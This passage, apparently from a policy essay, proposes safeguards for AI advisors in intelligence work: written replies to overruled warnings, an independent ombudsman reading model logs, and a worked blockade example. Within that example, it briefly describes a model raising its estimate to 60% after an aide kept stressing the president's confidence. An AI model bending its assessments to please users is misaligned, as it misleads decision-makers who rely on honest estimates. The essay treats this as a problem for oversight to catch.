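A government could also require leaders to reply in writing to any warning they overrule, as suggested earlier for a devil's advocate's papers. Britain has a similar rule for spending. If a department's top civil servant believes that a minister's plan is improper or poor value for money, they can refuse to proceed without a written order. In 2015 Richard Heaton of the Cabinet Office objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers ordered the payment anyway, and the charity closed within weeks. The rule didn't stop the ministers, but it put on record that the decision was theirs.

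Curlee proposes comparable rules for human intelligence analysts, and most of them could work for AI with some changes:

| Curlee's proposal | Version for an AI advisor | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who withdraw or substantially revise an assessment give written reasons, inform Congress's intelligence committees and preserve dissents | The same, with every earlier answer to the question attached | Yes, because software can save every version |
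| The ombudsman reports directly to the committees and can lose the job only after written notice | The same, and the ombudsman also searches the log for signs of pressure | Partly, because an AI may not recognise pressure or complain about it |
| The government gives written notice when it removes the head of the National Intelligence Council, and the ombudsman reviews the removal | The same when it replaces or retrains a model | Partly, because models change so often that only major changes could get a full review |
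| Published intelligence shows its date and the office that wrote it | It also names the model and includes the question | Yes |
| Agencies can't revoke security clearances as punishment for protected activity | The staff who run and check the AI get the same protection | Only for people |

The ombudsman's independence matters most. The ombudsman currently reports to a senior official under the Director of National Intelligence, which Curlee calls "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". An ombudsman with access to the log could notice, for example, that an aide had asked the same question eleven times and passed on only the last answer.

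Curlee admits there is reason to doubt whether any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, and aims only to make attacks on analysts harder. Betts's point that reforms decay applies here too, since a log can keep running for years after people stop reading it.

### What the safeguards cost

Every extra copy of a warning makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 15% with eight recipients and 55% with forty. American law already lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, and secret warnings could follow the same rule. A committee could also receive a sealed copy to open after a fixed period. Sealing it would reduce the risk of a leak, but nobody in Congress could object before the decision.

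Records may also encourage defensive warnings. If developers and analysts expect blame only for missed attacks, they will warn more often. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 months, a system gave 108 warnings, and an attack followed 8.3% of them. Suppose its operators lower the threshold so that it catches 95% of attacks instead of 90%, but gives false alarms in 30% of quiet months. It would then give about 307 warnings, and an attack would follow only 3.1% of them. A leader who had to answer every warning in writing would soon have an aide draft the replies and only sign them. Publishing the number of false alarms alongside the missed attacks would discourage defensive warnings, as would limiting how many warnings a year can require a reply.

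Leaders may respond to a permanent record by asking fewer questions or asking them elsewhere. One compromise is to let leaders explore ideas in private but require a formal, recorded estimate before certain decisions, such as using military force. A leader could still rehearse arguments in private and commit to a decision before requesting the formal estimate, but that is better than having no estimate on record.

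The opposite danger is that leaders defer to the AI. If overruling it requires a written explanation and following it requires none, following it becomes the easy choice. The AI and the company that trained it would then gain influence that nobody had voted to give them. Špecián considers this kind of influence a more fundamental problem than factual errors, because an advisor has to make value judgements about which views to emphasise and how to frame them. Requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting a warning would remove the imbalance. Having the AI estimate the results of each option without recommending one would also help. McMahon wants a human analyst to remain responsible for any analysis that uses AI, so that leaders have a person to question.

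### How one warning might pass through the system

In the earlier example, a president is considering a naval blockade and expects the enemy to give in within a week. Suppose the blockade costs $2 billion a week, and that if the enemy doesn't give in during the first week, it will probably hold out for sixteen weeks.

Before the president's staff discuss the plan with any AI, an analyst puts a neutral question to three models chosen the year before: how likely is the enemy to give in within a week? Their answers are 10%, 15% and 45%. The analyst checks the sources and finds that the third answer was based on an old report about food reserves. With the current report, that answer drops to 20%. The analyst signs an assessment that puts the chance at 15%, or "very unlikely" in the language of Directive 203. A colleague who thinks the enemy's leaders are badly divided puts it at 40%, and the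 assessment includes this dissent. At 15%, the blockade's expected cost is 0.15 × $2 billion + 0.85 × $32 billion, or $27.5 billion, instead of the $2 billion in the plan.

Because the plan depends on something the analysts think will probably not happen, a pre-agreed trigger requires the president to reply in writing before ordering the blockade. The president might reply that the blockade is worth months of effort. The armed forces would then have to plan and budget for months, and Congress could check whether they had. Or the president might reply that an enemy envoy has privately promised to give in. The analysts could then examine that claim and ask the models about it.

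Eight congressional leaders receive the assessment and the reply. A few days later, the ombudsman finds in the log that an aide had kept telling one model how confident the president was until it raised its estimate to 60%, and had then quoted that figure in a briefing. The ombudsman tells the president and the committees that the figure is unreliable. If the enemy hasn't given in after seven days, the procedure requires a new assessment and another written reply.

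The president could still get around many of these safeguards by writing a single empty sentence, dismissing the ombudsman or taking advice from a chatbot on a private phone. The blockade might then go ahead as first planned, but on the eighth day the president could not credibly claim that nobody had expected the enemy to hold out.
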